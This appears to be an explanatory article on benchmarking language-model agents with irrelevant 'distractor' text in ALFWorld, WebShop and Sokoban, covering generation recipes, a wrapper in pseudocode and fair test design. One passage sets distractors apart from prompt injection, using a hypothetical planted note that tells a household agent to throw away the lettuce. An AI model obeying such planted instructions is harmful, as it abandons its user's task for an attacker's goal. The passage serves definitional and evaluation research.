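# Testing language-model agents with irrelevant information in text environments

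## Text environments and what counts as a distractor

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps, one action at a time. In a text environment, a program simulates a small world, such as a kitchen, a web shop or a puzzle board, and describes it to the agent in words. The agent returns a short command, the program updates the world and describes the result, and this repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. Text environments take little compute to run, and the program itself can check whether the agent succeeded.

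Text environments make it easy to change what the agent reads. Researchers add text that is irrelevant to the task, such as extra household objects, advertisements or descriptions of unreachable places, and measure how many more attempts the agent fails. They usually call such an addition a "distractor". It can be hard to decide whether a particular sentence is a distractor, and the answer depends on how the environment works.

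### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one attempt at one task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on prompting models to reason in writing between actions, includes a complete short episode from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The goal is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. The first observation (the text that the agent gets at one step) lists 29 places in the kitchen, including thirteen cabinets, four stove burners and a fridge, but not what they contain. The agent goes to the fridge, opens it, and finds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It then goes to the dining table, where it finds sixteen objects, including a lettuce. It takes the lettuce, walks to the sink, cleans it, walks back and puts it down. The episode takes eight actions and counts as a success.

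At step $t$, the agent's context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains every observation and action so far, and its policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ gives the probability of each next action. The program computes a numerical reward from what happened in the simulated world. For example, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, and subtracts 0.1 for an invalid command.

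Even this clean episode contains a lot of irrelevant information. Fifteen of the sixteen objects on the table have nothing to do with the lettuce, and the agent never needs 26 of the 29 places. Researchers who add distractors are therefore adding to irrelevant information that the environment already contains.

### ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban

Three environments matter for research on distractors. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the household one, which translates scenes from a 3D simulator into text games. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, clean an object and put it away, heat one and put it away, cool one and put it away, or find two of a kind and put both away. Agents can train on 3,553 tasks, and the usual test set has 134 "unseen" games in rooms that do not occur in training. The observations come from templates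 ("You open the fridge 1. In it, you see..."), and a failed command returns only "Nothing happens". Most studies stop an episode after 50 steps.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock online store with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 shopping requests written by paid crowd workers, 500 of which form the test set. The agent types a search query, gets up to 50 results in pages of ten, opens products, picks options such as size and colour, and ends the episode by clicking "Buy". The language is much messier than ALFWorld's because the product titles are real and stuffed with keywords. Later work commonly allows only 15 steps, as *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) does. The human experts in the original study went through 11.3 pages on average, and in one case 114, so under this limit a distractor that uses up a few clicks can make an agent fail the episode. Test sets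 also vary. Rozanov and Rei use 100 requests, while Liu and colleagues use 500 with a reduced catalogue of 1,000 products. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even without distractors.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Liu and colleagues describe the board as a list of coordinates, with one line for each wall, box, target and player. In their example, the player stands at (4, 3), the box at (3, 3) and the target at (2, 1), counting rows from the top. The moves up, right, up, left, left solve it, but the model, after a paragraph of reasoning, chooses "right" and runs into a wall. They switched to coordinates because training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on the same puzzle shown as the more common grid of symbols brought no meaningful improvement.

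Liu and colleagues measured an average of 1,572 characters of text per step in ALFWorld, 3,063 in WebShop and 3,114 in Sokoban, so ten added sentences are a proportionally bigger change in ALFWorld than in WebShop.

### The admissible-action list

Many test setups include in the prompt a list of every command the program currently accepts. In the ALFWorld prompt of Liu and colleagues, the first such list has more than thirty entries, mostly of the form "go to cabinet 1". In WebShop the entries are the buttons on the page, and in Sokoban they are always up, down, left and right. An agent with a list only has to choose from it, whereas an agent without one has to compose its own commands and can name things that do not exist.

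Shridhar and colleagues first trained agents on lists of candidate commands from the game engine. These agents quickly overfitted, then scored zero in the 3D version of the same tasks, where no such list was available. The team switched to an agent that writes its commands word by word.

The list of available actions can reveal which distractors are text-only. A simulated distractor, meaning an irrelevant object that exists in the simulated world, gets an entry ("take mug 1 from shelf 2") once the agent stands beside it, but a text-only distractor, which exists only in the description, has no entry. An agent could learn to discard anything in the description that the list leaves out, without judging what is relevant to the goal.

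### Success rate and the WebShop score

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the whole task. On ALFWorld's test set one game is worth about 0.75 percentage points. WebShop also has a graded reward. Suppose that the request names $n_{\text{att}}$ attributes, $n_{\text{opt}}$ options and a price limit, and that the product the agent buys matches $m_{\text{att}}$ of those attributes and $m_{\text{opt}}$ of those options. Let $p$ be 1 if its price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Then

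$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + p}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

The fraction is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, with the price limit counted as one requirement. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and lowers the reward for buying the wrong kind of product, such as butter that carries the same labels as the plant-based meat requested. The task score is 100 times the average reward, and an episode counts as a success only if $r = 1$.

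For example, a request for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars has two attributes, one option and one price limit. An agent that buys the right sneakers in white earns 3/4, so the episode counts as 75 in the average score but as a failure in the success rate. In the original study, a simple rule (search for the whole request, buy the first result, choose no options) scored 45.6 but succeeded in only 9.6% of episodes. A distractor that makes the agent overlook the colour would lower the score a little and the success rate a lot, so a study that reports only the score can make an agent look more robust than it is.

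The reward also tends to be too low because it relies on exact matches and misses synonyms. When Yao and colleagues manually rescored 100 purchases made by expert workers, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9. However, any product that meets every requirement earns full reward, even if it isn't the one the request's writer had in mind. A product added to the catalogue as "irrelevant" is therefore another right answer if it satisfies the request.

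### A definition

A distractor is added information that leaves the goal, the effects of actions, the reward and the best course of action unchanged. Liu and colleagues give a formal version for text-only distractors, as part of a recipe for adding them during training. Let $s$ be the state of the environment, $g$ the goal, $\delta$ a piece of irrelevant text and $\epsilon$ the amount of it. The agent receives

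$$s' = \text{Augment}(s, \delta, \epsilon)$$

in place of $s$, while the program carries on with $s$. Written out over one step, the agent chooses $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'_t, g)$, but the next state is $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ and the reward is $R(s_t, a_t)$, both computed as if the extra text were not there. The text must also not interfere with the optimal policy: whatever was the best action given $s$ has to remain the best action given $s'$.

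The requirement that a distractor leave the best action unchanged does not follow from the others, and it is the easiest one to break by accident. Suppose the goal is to find two knives and put them in a drawer, and the added text mentions a dirty knife near the sink. The text changes neither the simulated world nor the reward, but an agent with no reason to doubt it would be right to walk to the sink, and any steps wasted there would be due to a flaw in the test.

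Older theory of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the behaviour that earned reward) has a similar definition. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) splits the state of the world into a part that the agent can influence and an "exogenous" part that it cannot control and that does not affect the first part, such as ducks wandering through a robot's field of view. If the reward depends only on the controllable part, then so does the best action, as *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark with visual distractors, explains. Text-only distractors fit this scheme well. Simulated ones do not quite fit, because the agent can control some of them. It can pick up an irrelevant mug, for example, even though the best plan never touches it.

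### False information, failed actions and planted instructions

Several other disturbances resemble distractors, and some benchmarks mix them under the heading of "noise". The lettuce episode shows where they part ways.

False information changes what it is reasonable to do. If the observation at the dining table left out the lettuce and called the table empty, the program would still let the agent take the lettuce, but a sensible reader would search elsewhere. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises a setting of this kind, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes while the environment moves on from the true state. This setting has the same split between $s'$ and $s$ as above, but it does not guarantee that the best action stays the same.

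The program might also answer "Nothing happens" when "open fridge 1" is the right command. This changes the effects of actions, so reading more carefully would not help the agent. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents under several kinds of noise, found that failed executions were the most harmful kind of tool noise, lowering the average performance score to 0.31. Incomplete or redundant information had relatively mild effects. The paper attributes this difference to failed calls cutting the agent off from feedback altogether, whereas redundant text still contains the useful signal. A single robustness score averaged over all these disturbances is therefore a poor measure of distraction. *AgentPerturb* (2026) separates disturbances into missing, redundant and incorrect information, and only the redundant kind corresponds to distractors.

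In malicious injection, an attacker plants an instruction in text that the agent will read, such as a note on the fridge telling it to throw the lettuce away. This could meet the formal definition of a distractor, because the world, the reward and the best action for the original goal are unchanged. However, an injected instruction gives the agent another goal, and the tester wants to know whether the agent obeys it. With a distractor, the tester wants to know whether the agent still completes its own task. These are different abilities, since an agent might ignore thirty useless kitchen objects and still follow the note. The definition should therefore exclude added text that contains an instruction meant to redirect the agent. Advertisements that urge the reader to shop today are close to this border.

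### From school mathematics to agents

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known forerunner of these tests in language-model research, though it uses no environment. The researchers took 100 school mathematics problems that models of the time could solve and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. The resulting dataset, GSM-IC, has 58,052 examples. One problem says that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years, then asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence mentions the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The answer is 24 with or without it, and the researchers checked by hand that their additions did not change the solutions.

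Of the problems that a model solved in their original form, it solved at most 18% consistently across all types of added sentence. This measure is strict, since one wrong answer on one variant means the whole problem counts as failed. The models could still find the answers. With 20 attempts per problem, at least one was right up to 99.7% of the time. These models are long obsolete, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that newer models are significantly sensitive too. Their benchmark controls exactly where distractors attach to the chain of reasoning, and the distractors affected both the steps that the models chose and the arithmetic within them.

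Unlike a model solving a mathematics problem, an agent encounters new distractors at every step, and old ones may stay in its context as part of the history. It can often recover from a mistake by taking extra steps, though in Sokoban one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Testing agents with distractors is meant to show whether they can pick out what matters, as Shi and colleagues asked of their models, and whether their skill depends on tidy inputs. An agent that has only read ALFWorld's templates may have learned to act on their exact form, so any unfamiliar sentence could disrupt its performance, even an obviously useless one. Results from Shridhar and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. When they replaced the templated goals with ones in people's own words, their agent's success rate in the 3D version fell from 19% to 8% in familiar rooms and from 10% to 3% in new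 ones. The tasks were no harder, though the new goals used many words the agent had not seen in training, which may explain part of the drop.

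## How distractor text is generated and inserted

Liu and colleagues at Meta devised the best-documented method for adding distractor text, which they used to train agents. Training with distractors in the observations mostly raised the agents' success in other environments, but the paper reports no test with distractors present. Testers can still use the method because it changes only what the agent reads.

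A short program generates the distractors without a language model. It draws words at random from fixed lists, puts them into template sentences and adds the sentences to the observation. The information volume, ε, sets how many sentences it adds. The program doesn't change the simulated world, so every distractor made this way is text-only.

### Household objects in ALFWorld

For ALFWorld, the program invents objects that are not in the room. To make one sentence, it goes through five steps:

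1. Draw an object type from a list of 28, mostly kitchenware such as bowls, jugs, sponges and lids.
2. Give the object a number. ALFWorld names everything by type and number, so if the scene already has a jug 1, the invented one needs another number, such as jug 2.
3. Draw a trivial descriptor from a list of 19, such as "sticky", "tipped over" or "covered in dust".
4. Put both into a template, such as "You notice a ... that looks ..." or a similar one that places the object near the sink.
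5. Insert the sentence at a random position in the observation.

The program repeats this until it has added

$$n = \lfloor \epsilon / 12 \rfloor$$

sentences, where the brackets mean rounding down. The 12 is the estimated length of one sentence in tokens, the word pieces in which a language model reads text, so ε is roughly a token budget here. A value of 120 gives ten sentences and 360 gives thirty.

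Here is an invented example with ε at 24, which gives two sentences (in italics):

> You open the fridge 1. *Near the sink, there is a jug 1 that is covered in dust.* In it, you see a cup 1, an egg 1, a potato 2, and a potato 1. *You notice a thermos 1 that looks greasy.*

The jug is now mentioned between the fridge and the words "In it", so a reader could think the egg is in the jug. The word list also contains knives, mugs and other objects used in ALFWorld goals, and a tester has to exclude any that are the target.

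The program draws new text for every observation, so the thermos will probably be gone at the next step, replaced by other objects. The distractors are not very varied, because the lists allow only 28 × 19 = 532 combinations of object and descriptor. With 25 sentences per observation, an agent that uses all 50 steps of an episode reads 1,250 sentences, which would cover about nine in ten of the combinations if all are equally likely.

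### Advertisements and unsuitable products in WebShop

In WebShop, the program adds text to results pages, which list products, and to product pages, which each describe one product.

Advertisements go on both. The program draws one of 20 promotional phrases and one of 20 clothing categories and joins them in a fixed template, for example "[AD] selling fast — shop thermal layers today!" Product pages also get trivial features, which come from a list of 14 ready-made pairs of label and text. One is "shipping note: ships within 5-7 days". Others make little sense, such as "return policy: soft fleece interior". The numbers of features and advertisements on a product page are

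$$k_{\text{features}} = \max(1, \lfloor \epsilon/25 \rfloor), \qquad k_{\text{ads}} = \max(1, \lfloor \epsilon/30 \rfloor)$$

so even a tiny ε adds one of each.

Results pages get fake products as well as advertisements. The program combines one of 14 garments with one of 15 remarks, most of them drawbacks, and adds a warning. A real entry on a results page consists of a product code, a title and a price. With two distractors after it, an invented page might read:

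> B000000001 | Men's Slim-Fit Oxford Shirt | $18.50
> *Warning: zipper broken cardigan (cannot be selected)*
> *[AD] selling fast — shop thermal layers today!*

The cardigan has no code, no price and no button, and its label practically tells the agent to ignore it. The other template ends in "likely unsuitable". The program reserves ten extra slots on each results page and fills

$$k_{\text{results}} = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon}{100} \cdot \alpha \cdot 10 \right\rfloor, 10\right)$$

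of them with a mix of advertisements and fake products. The factor α appears only in an example, where ε is 100 and α is 0.5, giving five entries. Liu and colleagues do not state which α they used in their experiments. This formula also has no minimum of one, so with α at 0.5 any ε below 20 leaves the results page clean.

All the advertisements and fake products are for clothing. The same formula could therefore produce a harder test for an agent shopping for a shirt, because the distractors resemble what it is looking for, than for an agent shopping for a lamp, which can easily dismiss them.

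### Unreachable objects in Sokoban

For Sokoban, the program picks coordinates outside the area that the player can reach and places an object there. It has seven objects to choose from, including a broken crate, a faded sign and a leaking pipe, and five phrases for where they are, such as "beyond the wall" or "on a blocked corridor". On a board of six rows and six columns, numbered from 0 to 5, an added line could be:

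> (7, 2) shows a leaking pipe (beyond the wall; unreachable).

These lines go at the end, after the real board. Their number is

$$k = \max(1, \lfloor \epsilon/10 \rfloor)$$

because Liu and colleagues estimate 10 tokens per line. A value of 50 gives five lines and 150 gives fifteen.

Of the three environments, Sokoban makes it easiest to be sure that the added text is irrelevant. The player can't leave the board, so an object outside it at (7, 2) can't block or help a push, and mentioning it doesn't change the best move, whatever the goal. In contrast, whether a dusty jug near the sink matters depends on what the agent is looking for. But the added Sokoban lines are easy to recognise, because each contains the word "unreachable" and none has the form of the real lines ("Wall at (0, 0)").

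### Equal values of ε are not equal doses

The formulas turn the same ε into different amounts of text. At ε = 100, an ALFWorld observation gets 8 sentences, a Sokoban board gets 10 lines, and a WebShop product page gets 7 sentences (4 features and 3 advertisements). A WebShop results page gets 5 entries if α is 0.5. At ε = 300, the ALFWorld observation gets 25 sentences, the Sokoban board 30 lines, and the product page 22 sentences. With the same α, the formula gives 15 entries for the results page, but the page has only ten slots, so it gets 10. In ALFWorld and Sokoban, ε approximates a number of tokens, but on a results page it acts as a percentage of the available slots, scaled by α.

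Liu and colleagues chose a separate ε for each environment and for each of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Checkpoint V1 is the model after a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Checkpoint V2 is the model after fine-tuning on example episodes, mostly expert demonstrations from a simulated science laboratory. The table converts the ε values into amounts of text. Its character counts are estimates based on averages over the word lists and the quoted templates, which give about 52 characters for an ALFWorld sentence, 62 for a Sokoban line and 50 for an entry on a results page, including the space or line break. The last column compares the added text with the average lengths without distractors (1,572 characters in ALFWorld, 3,063 in WebShop and 3,114 in Sokoban).

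| Model | Observation | ε | Episodes with distractors | Added per observation | Added characters | Share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | 300 | 100% | 25 sentences | 1,300 | 83% |
| V1 | WebShop results page | 30 | 100% | 1 entry (if α = 0.5) | 50 | 2% |
| V1 | WebShop product page | 30 | 100% | 1 feature, 1 advertisement | 90 | 3% |
| V1 | Sokoban | 80 | 100% | 8 lines | 500 | 16% |
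| V2 | ALFWorld | 200 | 50% | 16 sentences | 830 | 53% |
| V2 | WebShop results page | 40 | 50% | 2 entries (if α = 0.5) | 100 | 3% |
| V2 | WebShop product page | 40 | 50% | 1 feature, 1 advertisement | 90 | 3% |
| V2 | Sokoban | 80 | 50% | 8 lines | 500 | 16% |

For V1, ε is ten times as large in ALFWorld as in WebShop, but the ALFWorld agent gets about 26 times as many added characters as a WebShop agent on a results page. Even if α were 1, the results page would have only three added entries. For V2, the higher WebShop value of 40 does not affect product pages, because both formulas still round down to one.

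The percentages also depend on what counts as the observation. The averages evidently cover the whole prompt, including the instructions, history and list of actions. In the paper's Sokoban example, the board takes up 26 lines and about 390 characters, and most of the rest is rules. Eight added lines are 16% of the average prompt, but they more than double the number of characters in the board description. The difference is larger in ALFWorld, where the fridge observation above has 84 characters without distractors, and 25 added sentences would be about 15 times as long as that.

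The paper's main text gives the share of episodes with distractors as 50%, while its list of settings gives 100% for V1 and 50% for V2. The random choice to include distractors is made once per episode, so a V2 agent trained on some episodes with no distractors and others with 16 distractor sentences at every step, an average of 8 per step.

For training, Liu and colleagues suggest raising ε until success in the training environment drops significantly. Testers comparing environments would do better to report the number of added sentences and characters, since ε alone is a poor indicator of either.

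### Text from another source

Making word lists takes some knowledge of the environment. A tester who knows less about it can insert text from another source. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a sentence to an ALFWorld observation that begins "there is a monitor showing a shopping webpage:" followed by a random WebShop observation. Because the inserted text appears on a monitor in the room, the observation still makes sense as a description.

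Pasting WebShop text into an ALFWorld prompt can add a lot of distractor text, because the average WebShop prompt is about twice as long as the average ALFWorld prompt. Testers should paste only the text of the web page, because the full WebShop prompt also contains a shopping request and an instruction to choose an action, which would give the agent a second goal. For testers who know the environment better, Liu and colleagues suggest static details ("the wall is painted blue") or redundant ones ("the apple is red").

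Distractor text can also come from ordinary prose. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests whether a model can track the state of a world of ten boxes while reading a series of steps. The researchers added a random sentence to each step, drawn from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts from the 1960s. ChatGPT could still pick out the useful information. The researchers suspect that writing the steps in an artificial language helped, because it made them look very different from the added sentences. This advantage faded when the prompt contained more worked examples.

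If that explanation is right, random prose may be a weak distractor in environments with rigid templates, since an agent can pick it out by style alone. Random prose is more varied, though. A large corpus contains far more sentences than the ALFWorld lists can produce, so an agent is less likely to memorise them.

### Real objects in the simulator

A tester can also put irrelevant objects into the simulated world, and the program then describes them the way it describes everything else. This takes more work than adding text, and the resulting distractors behave differently from added text.

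An agent that reads about a thermos may try to take it. If the thermos is text-only, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", and the agent loses one step. If the thermos is a simulated object, the agent picks it up. ALFWorld agents can carry only one object at a time, so the agent then has to put the thermos down before it can pick up the lettuce.

The two kinds also differ in when the agent reads them. A simulated thermos in a closed cabinet appears only if the agent opens the cabinet, and it is still there when the agent comes back. The recipe's sentences appear at every step, wherever the agent is, so ten added sentences per observation give the agent much more to read than ten simulated objects.

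Some environments have a setting that can be used to add extra objects. TextWorld, the game engine behind ALFWorld, generates text games from a specification. *TextWorld* (2018) says that the specification includes the number of rooms, the number of objects and the length of the quest, and that the generator spreads the objects evenly at random across the rooms. An example in the TextWorld documentation asks for five objects and a quest of length two, with a fixed random seed. Asking for fifteen objects and the same quest length would add objects that the quest doesn't need. But it might also produce a different quest, so the two games would not necessarily be a matched pair.

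*TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022), a fast simulator for text games, lets the tester set how many distractor ingredients appear in its cooking game, as well as how many ingredients the recipe needs. The agent must read the recipe, collect the ingredients, prepare them and eat the meal. In one example, the recipe calls for a purple potato and a yellow bell pepper, which are both in the garden. A green apple and a red hot pepper lie on the kitchen counter, next to the cookbook. The 12-step solution uses neither, but the agent sees both before it sees either of the ingredients it needs. Games are deterministic and can be regenerated from a seed, so the tester can give every agent the same distractors in the same places.

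Useless objects can also be of a kind that the task might require. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds TextWorld games with locked doors and containers, and adds keys that the agent can pick up but that do not help with the task. In TextWorld, a key opens a door only if the designer has declared that the two match, so the designer can make a useless key by leaving out that declaration. In a game with locked doors, an agent can't dismiss a key as easily as a dusty jug, and it may have to try the key to find out whether it works. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies 274 ALFWorld games by adding objects similar to the target.

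Distractors take more care to keep irrelevant the more they resemble useful information. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a system that generates office tasks with distractors and checks them. One task asks whether a company's Asia-Pacific metal suppliers deliver on time. The answer depends on 96 rows of an 800-row delivery log. Of those 96, 78 were on time, or 81.25%, which is below the required 90%. The distractors include 12 rows under a retired category name, 8 rows for suppliers that have moved to another region, and a rule with an 85% threshold for a different measure.

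AutoGym writes down the solution before it creates any data. It then builds the environment with the distractors in it, computes the answer from the finished data, and checks that the distractors have not changed that answer. It also checks that no other answer is equally defensible. It repairs flawed tasks and discards those it cannot fix.

Before these checks, 57% of one set of 350 tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score over eight attempts was below 0.30. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% of them were hard. Noronha and colleagues attribute the change to the removal of tasks that were hard because of defects. Not all of those defects came from distractors, but broken tasks seem easy to mistake for difficult ones. The paper's distractor settings also include access restrictions and cut-off search results, but these change what the agent's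 actions achieve, so they are not distractors in the sense used here.

### A wrapper for any text environment

Text-only distractors do not require any change to the environment's own code. A wrapper, a layer of code between environment and agent, can add them. It passes the agent's actions on unchanged and edits only the observations that come back. Many environments share a common interface with two functions, one that starts an episode and one that carries out an action, so the same wrapper can serve all of them with small adjustments. In pseudocode:

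```
DistractorWrapper(env, make_sentence, count, place, prob, seed):

  reset(task):
      obs, goal, actions = env.reset(task)
      t = 0
      active = random_number(seed, task) < prob    # one draw per episode
      return add(obs), goal, actions

  step(action):
      obs, reward, done, actions = env.step(action)    # true state and reward
      t = t + 1
      return add(obs), reward, done, actions

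  add(obs):
      if not active: return obs
      rng = random_generator(seed, task, t)
      parts = split(obs)                   # into sentences, entries or lines
      repeat count(obs) times:
          s = make_sentence(join(parts), goal, rng)
          if place == "random": i = rng.integer(0, length(parts))
          else:                 i = length(parts)
          insert s into parts at position i
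      save task, t, obs and parts to a log
      return join(parts)
```

Each environment needs its own `count` and `make_sentence`. For ALFWorld they could look like this:

```
count(obs) = floor(epsilon / 12)

make_sentence(text, goal, rng):
    kind   = rng.choice(object types that the goal does not mention)
    number = a number that no object of this kind has
    look   = rng.choice(descriptors)
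    return fill(rng.choice(templates), kind, number, look)
```

For Sokoban, `place` is "end", `split` works on lines and `count` is max(1, floor(epsilon / 10)). For WebShop, `count` must first check the page type. Setting `prob` to 0 produces clean episodes for comparison. The tester can use the log to check whether an inserted sentence in a failed episode was actually relevant.

Excluding object types that the goal mentions is an addition to the recipe of Liu and colleagues. Distractors also need numbers that don't match those of real objects. A wrapper that reads only the observation can't detect a real mug 2 in a closed cabinet and might insert another mug 2, so it should get the full list of objects from the simulator, if the simulator provides one.

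Many agents see some earlier observations again at each step. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the WebShop agent sees the current observation and the previous two, and the Sokoban agent sees the current observation and the previous one. A WebShop agent can therefore read the same advertisement three times if the wrapper edits each observation before it enters the history, but only once if the wrapper edits just the newest observation and leaves the history clean. The amount of distractor text the agent reads can thus differ by a factor of three at the same ε.

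The wrapper draws new distractors at every step, as in the original recipe. To keep an invented object in place, the wrapper can instead store the sentences for each location and reuse them when the agent returns. The thermos would then be on the same counter every time, but reaching for it would still have no effect.

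## Designing a fair test

A distractor test is unfair if the added text is relevant to the task after all, because an agent that takes it seriously loses points for good judgement. The test is too easy if the text is labelled as useless, because an agent can then skip it without judging its relevance. The word lists of Liu and colleagues contain examples of both faults.

### When the added text matters after all

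An agent that has to find two knives would be right to go after an invented one, and the ALFWorld recipe often produces invented knives. If the program draws all 28 object types equally often, at least one invented knife appears in 30% of observations with ten invented sentences and 60% of observations with 25.

For ALFWorld, the paper gives each invented object an unused number, but this only prevents duplicate names. Under the published procedure, the program can still draw the type of object the agent needs. A knife with a new number is especially tempting to an agent that has to find two knives, and the same goes for mugs and plates. The descriptors can add to the problem, because a mug that is "still warm" looks promising to an agent that has to heat a mug.

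The wrapper excludes object types that the goal names, which removes most of these cases, but it misses objects that the agent needs and the goal doesn't name. Liu and colleagues mention "slice an apple" as an example task, which requires a knife. A safer rule is to also exclude every object type that appears in a known solution.

In WebShop, the trivial features added to product pages include "fabric: machine wash cold", but shoppers often ask for machine-washable clothes. Suppose a request names two attributes, one option and a price limit, and the agent finds a shirt that meets everything except "machine washable". The added line suggests that the shirt meets this requirement too, so the agent buys it, earns 3/4 of the reward and fails the episode because it believed the product page. With one added feature per page, this line would appear on about one product page in fourteen. "Runs half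 size large" could similarly lead an agent to choose a smaller size than the shopper asked for. Liu and colleagues restrict the fake products on results pages to types and features that the shopper does not want, but they describe no such restriction for the features added to product pages.

This text was written for training, where an occasional misleading knife may do little damage, but in a test each one can be counted as a failure by the agent.

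### Distractors that give themselves away

A filter that searches for a few patterns, such as "[AD]", "unreachable" and "cannot be selected", could delete the recipe's advertisements, Sokoban lines and fake products without any information about the goal. An agent that scores well may have learned only to ignore text containing such patterns, and could still be misled by an advertisement that looks like an ordinary product.

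Deleting the labels is not a good fix, because they help to keep the text irrelevant. Without "cannot be selected", a cardigan on the results page might be worth clicking, and the agent would be acting on false information. Text-only distractors often become more misleading as they become more convincing. A simulated distractor can be convincing without being misleading, since the agent can open the cardigan's page, see that it is the wrong size and go back.

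The admissible-action list also reveals which objects exist only in the text, because it has no entries for them. A tester can run every condition with and without the list rather than add fake entries, which would misinform the agent about what it can do. If distractors hurt performance more without the list, the agent was probably using it to filter them out.

A tester can also show a person some observations without the goal and ask them to cross out whatever was added. If the person succeeds, the form of the added text is enough to identify it. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) study agents that write reusable lessons from noisy experience. They forbid labels that describe material added to a spreadsheet or document folder as irrelevant. When they delete parts of a log to simulate data loss, they don't mark the gap, because a mark would show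 the agent where to be careful.

### Sentences that go out of date

An inserted sentence that is true and harmless at one step can become false at the next. "The lettuce looks unwashed" is accurate until the agent washes the lettuce. If the sentence appears again afterwards, a careful agent may go back to the sink. Similarly, "The microwave is closed" becomes false when the agent opens the microwave. A program that draws sentences from a list can't detect these changes.

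Yu and colleagues concluded that any text inserted into ALFWorld observations might contradict a later state, so they only repeat genuine observations. The program repeats lines from the current observation in some tasks and from the previous one in others. It quotes each line under the heading "Observation log" with the step number, so that an old line does not read as a description of the present. It leaves out lines that restate the goal or give instructions, and adds at most 900 characters. An automatic check confirms that the permitted commands, the rewards and the changes in the simulated world match those in the episode without the added text.

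Replay is safer in this way, but it gives the tester somewhat less control. Repeating a short observation, such as the contents of the fridge, adds far less text than 25 invented sentences. The agent has also seen all of the text before, so replay tests how it copes with repetition more than whether it can reject a new and tempting object. The heading makes the replayed lines easy to spot, though here it is needed to keep them truthful.

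Yu and colleagues allow new sentences in the task instructions but check them against the ALFWorld room. A sentence may name only objects and places that appear in the first observation or the goal, which rules out an invented jug. It also must not contradict what is in the room or request an action that the agent could carry out.

### VitaBench 2.0's rules for distractors

The most detailed published rules for convincing distractors come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*. In this benchmark, agents order food, book services and arrange travel for 56 simulated users, and have to work out each user's preferences from earlier conversations and purchases. A language model fills the simulated shops with wrong choices. Its instructions divide the requirements of a task into those that the user states and those that only the user's history reveals. Each wrong choice added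 to test the use of preferences must then meet three conditions:

1. It satisfies everything in the literal request, so that the agent can't dismiss it at once.
2. It clearly violates at least one preference. If the user wants sugar-free coffee, "full sugar" is a valid distractor and "low sugar" is not, because an evaluator might accept it. If the user likes card-based games, chess is valid, but Catan is not, because it arguably involves cards.
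3. The agent can find it, which means that its name and tags contain the words that an agent is likely to search for.

Chen and colleagues require each environment to have exactly one product that meets every criterion, and a written reason why each other choice is wrong. The right product must not come from any of the first five merchants or the one with the highest rating, so an agent can't succeed by taking the top result. A strong model checks each environment for contradictions, and human experts then review it.

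The second condition is the most useful one for other environments. A WebShop tester can apply it by computing the reward for every product added to the catalogue and rejecting any that would earn the full reward. The written reasons also help, because a tester who can't say why a product is wrong has probably created a second right answer. The agent must not see them. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) follow a looser rule in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*. Their distractors have to be on topic but not critical, and people check every task by hand.

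VitaBench 2.0 uses distractors to make its tasks hard, so its scores do not isolate the effect of distraction. Measuring that effect requires comparing scores on the same tasks with and without the distractors.

### Controls

In the basic comparison, the agent attempts every episode twice, once without distractors and once with them. The room, the goal, the step limit and the prompt stay the same. The effect of the distractors is the success rate without them minus the success rate with them.

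Distractors also make the prompt longer, and length alone might lower the success rate. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated the two effects in a simple search task. A long text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. With neutral filler around the statement, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With statements about other secret codes in the same positions, it answered 11 to 21% correctly.

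Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river itself a different code, which are false information rather than distractors. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97 to 100% across five small models. This is a lookup task, so the results do not show how length affects an agent that has to plan.

By contrast, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that Llama and Mistral models got worse as their input grew, even when the filler was only whitespace. But whitespace itself may lower scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Yinuo Liu's model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. Hiding the filler from the model while keeping the gap it leaves is also a poor control. In the search task, this lowered the score by 46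 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it.

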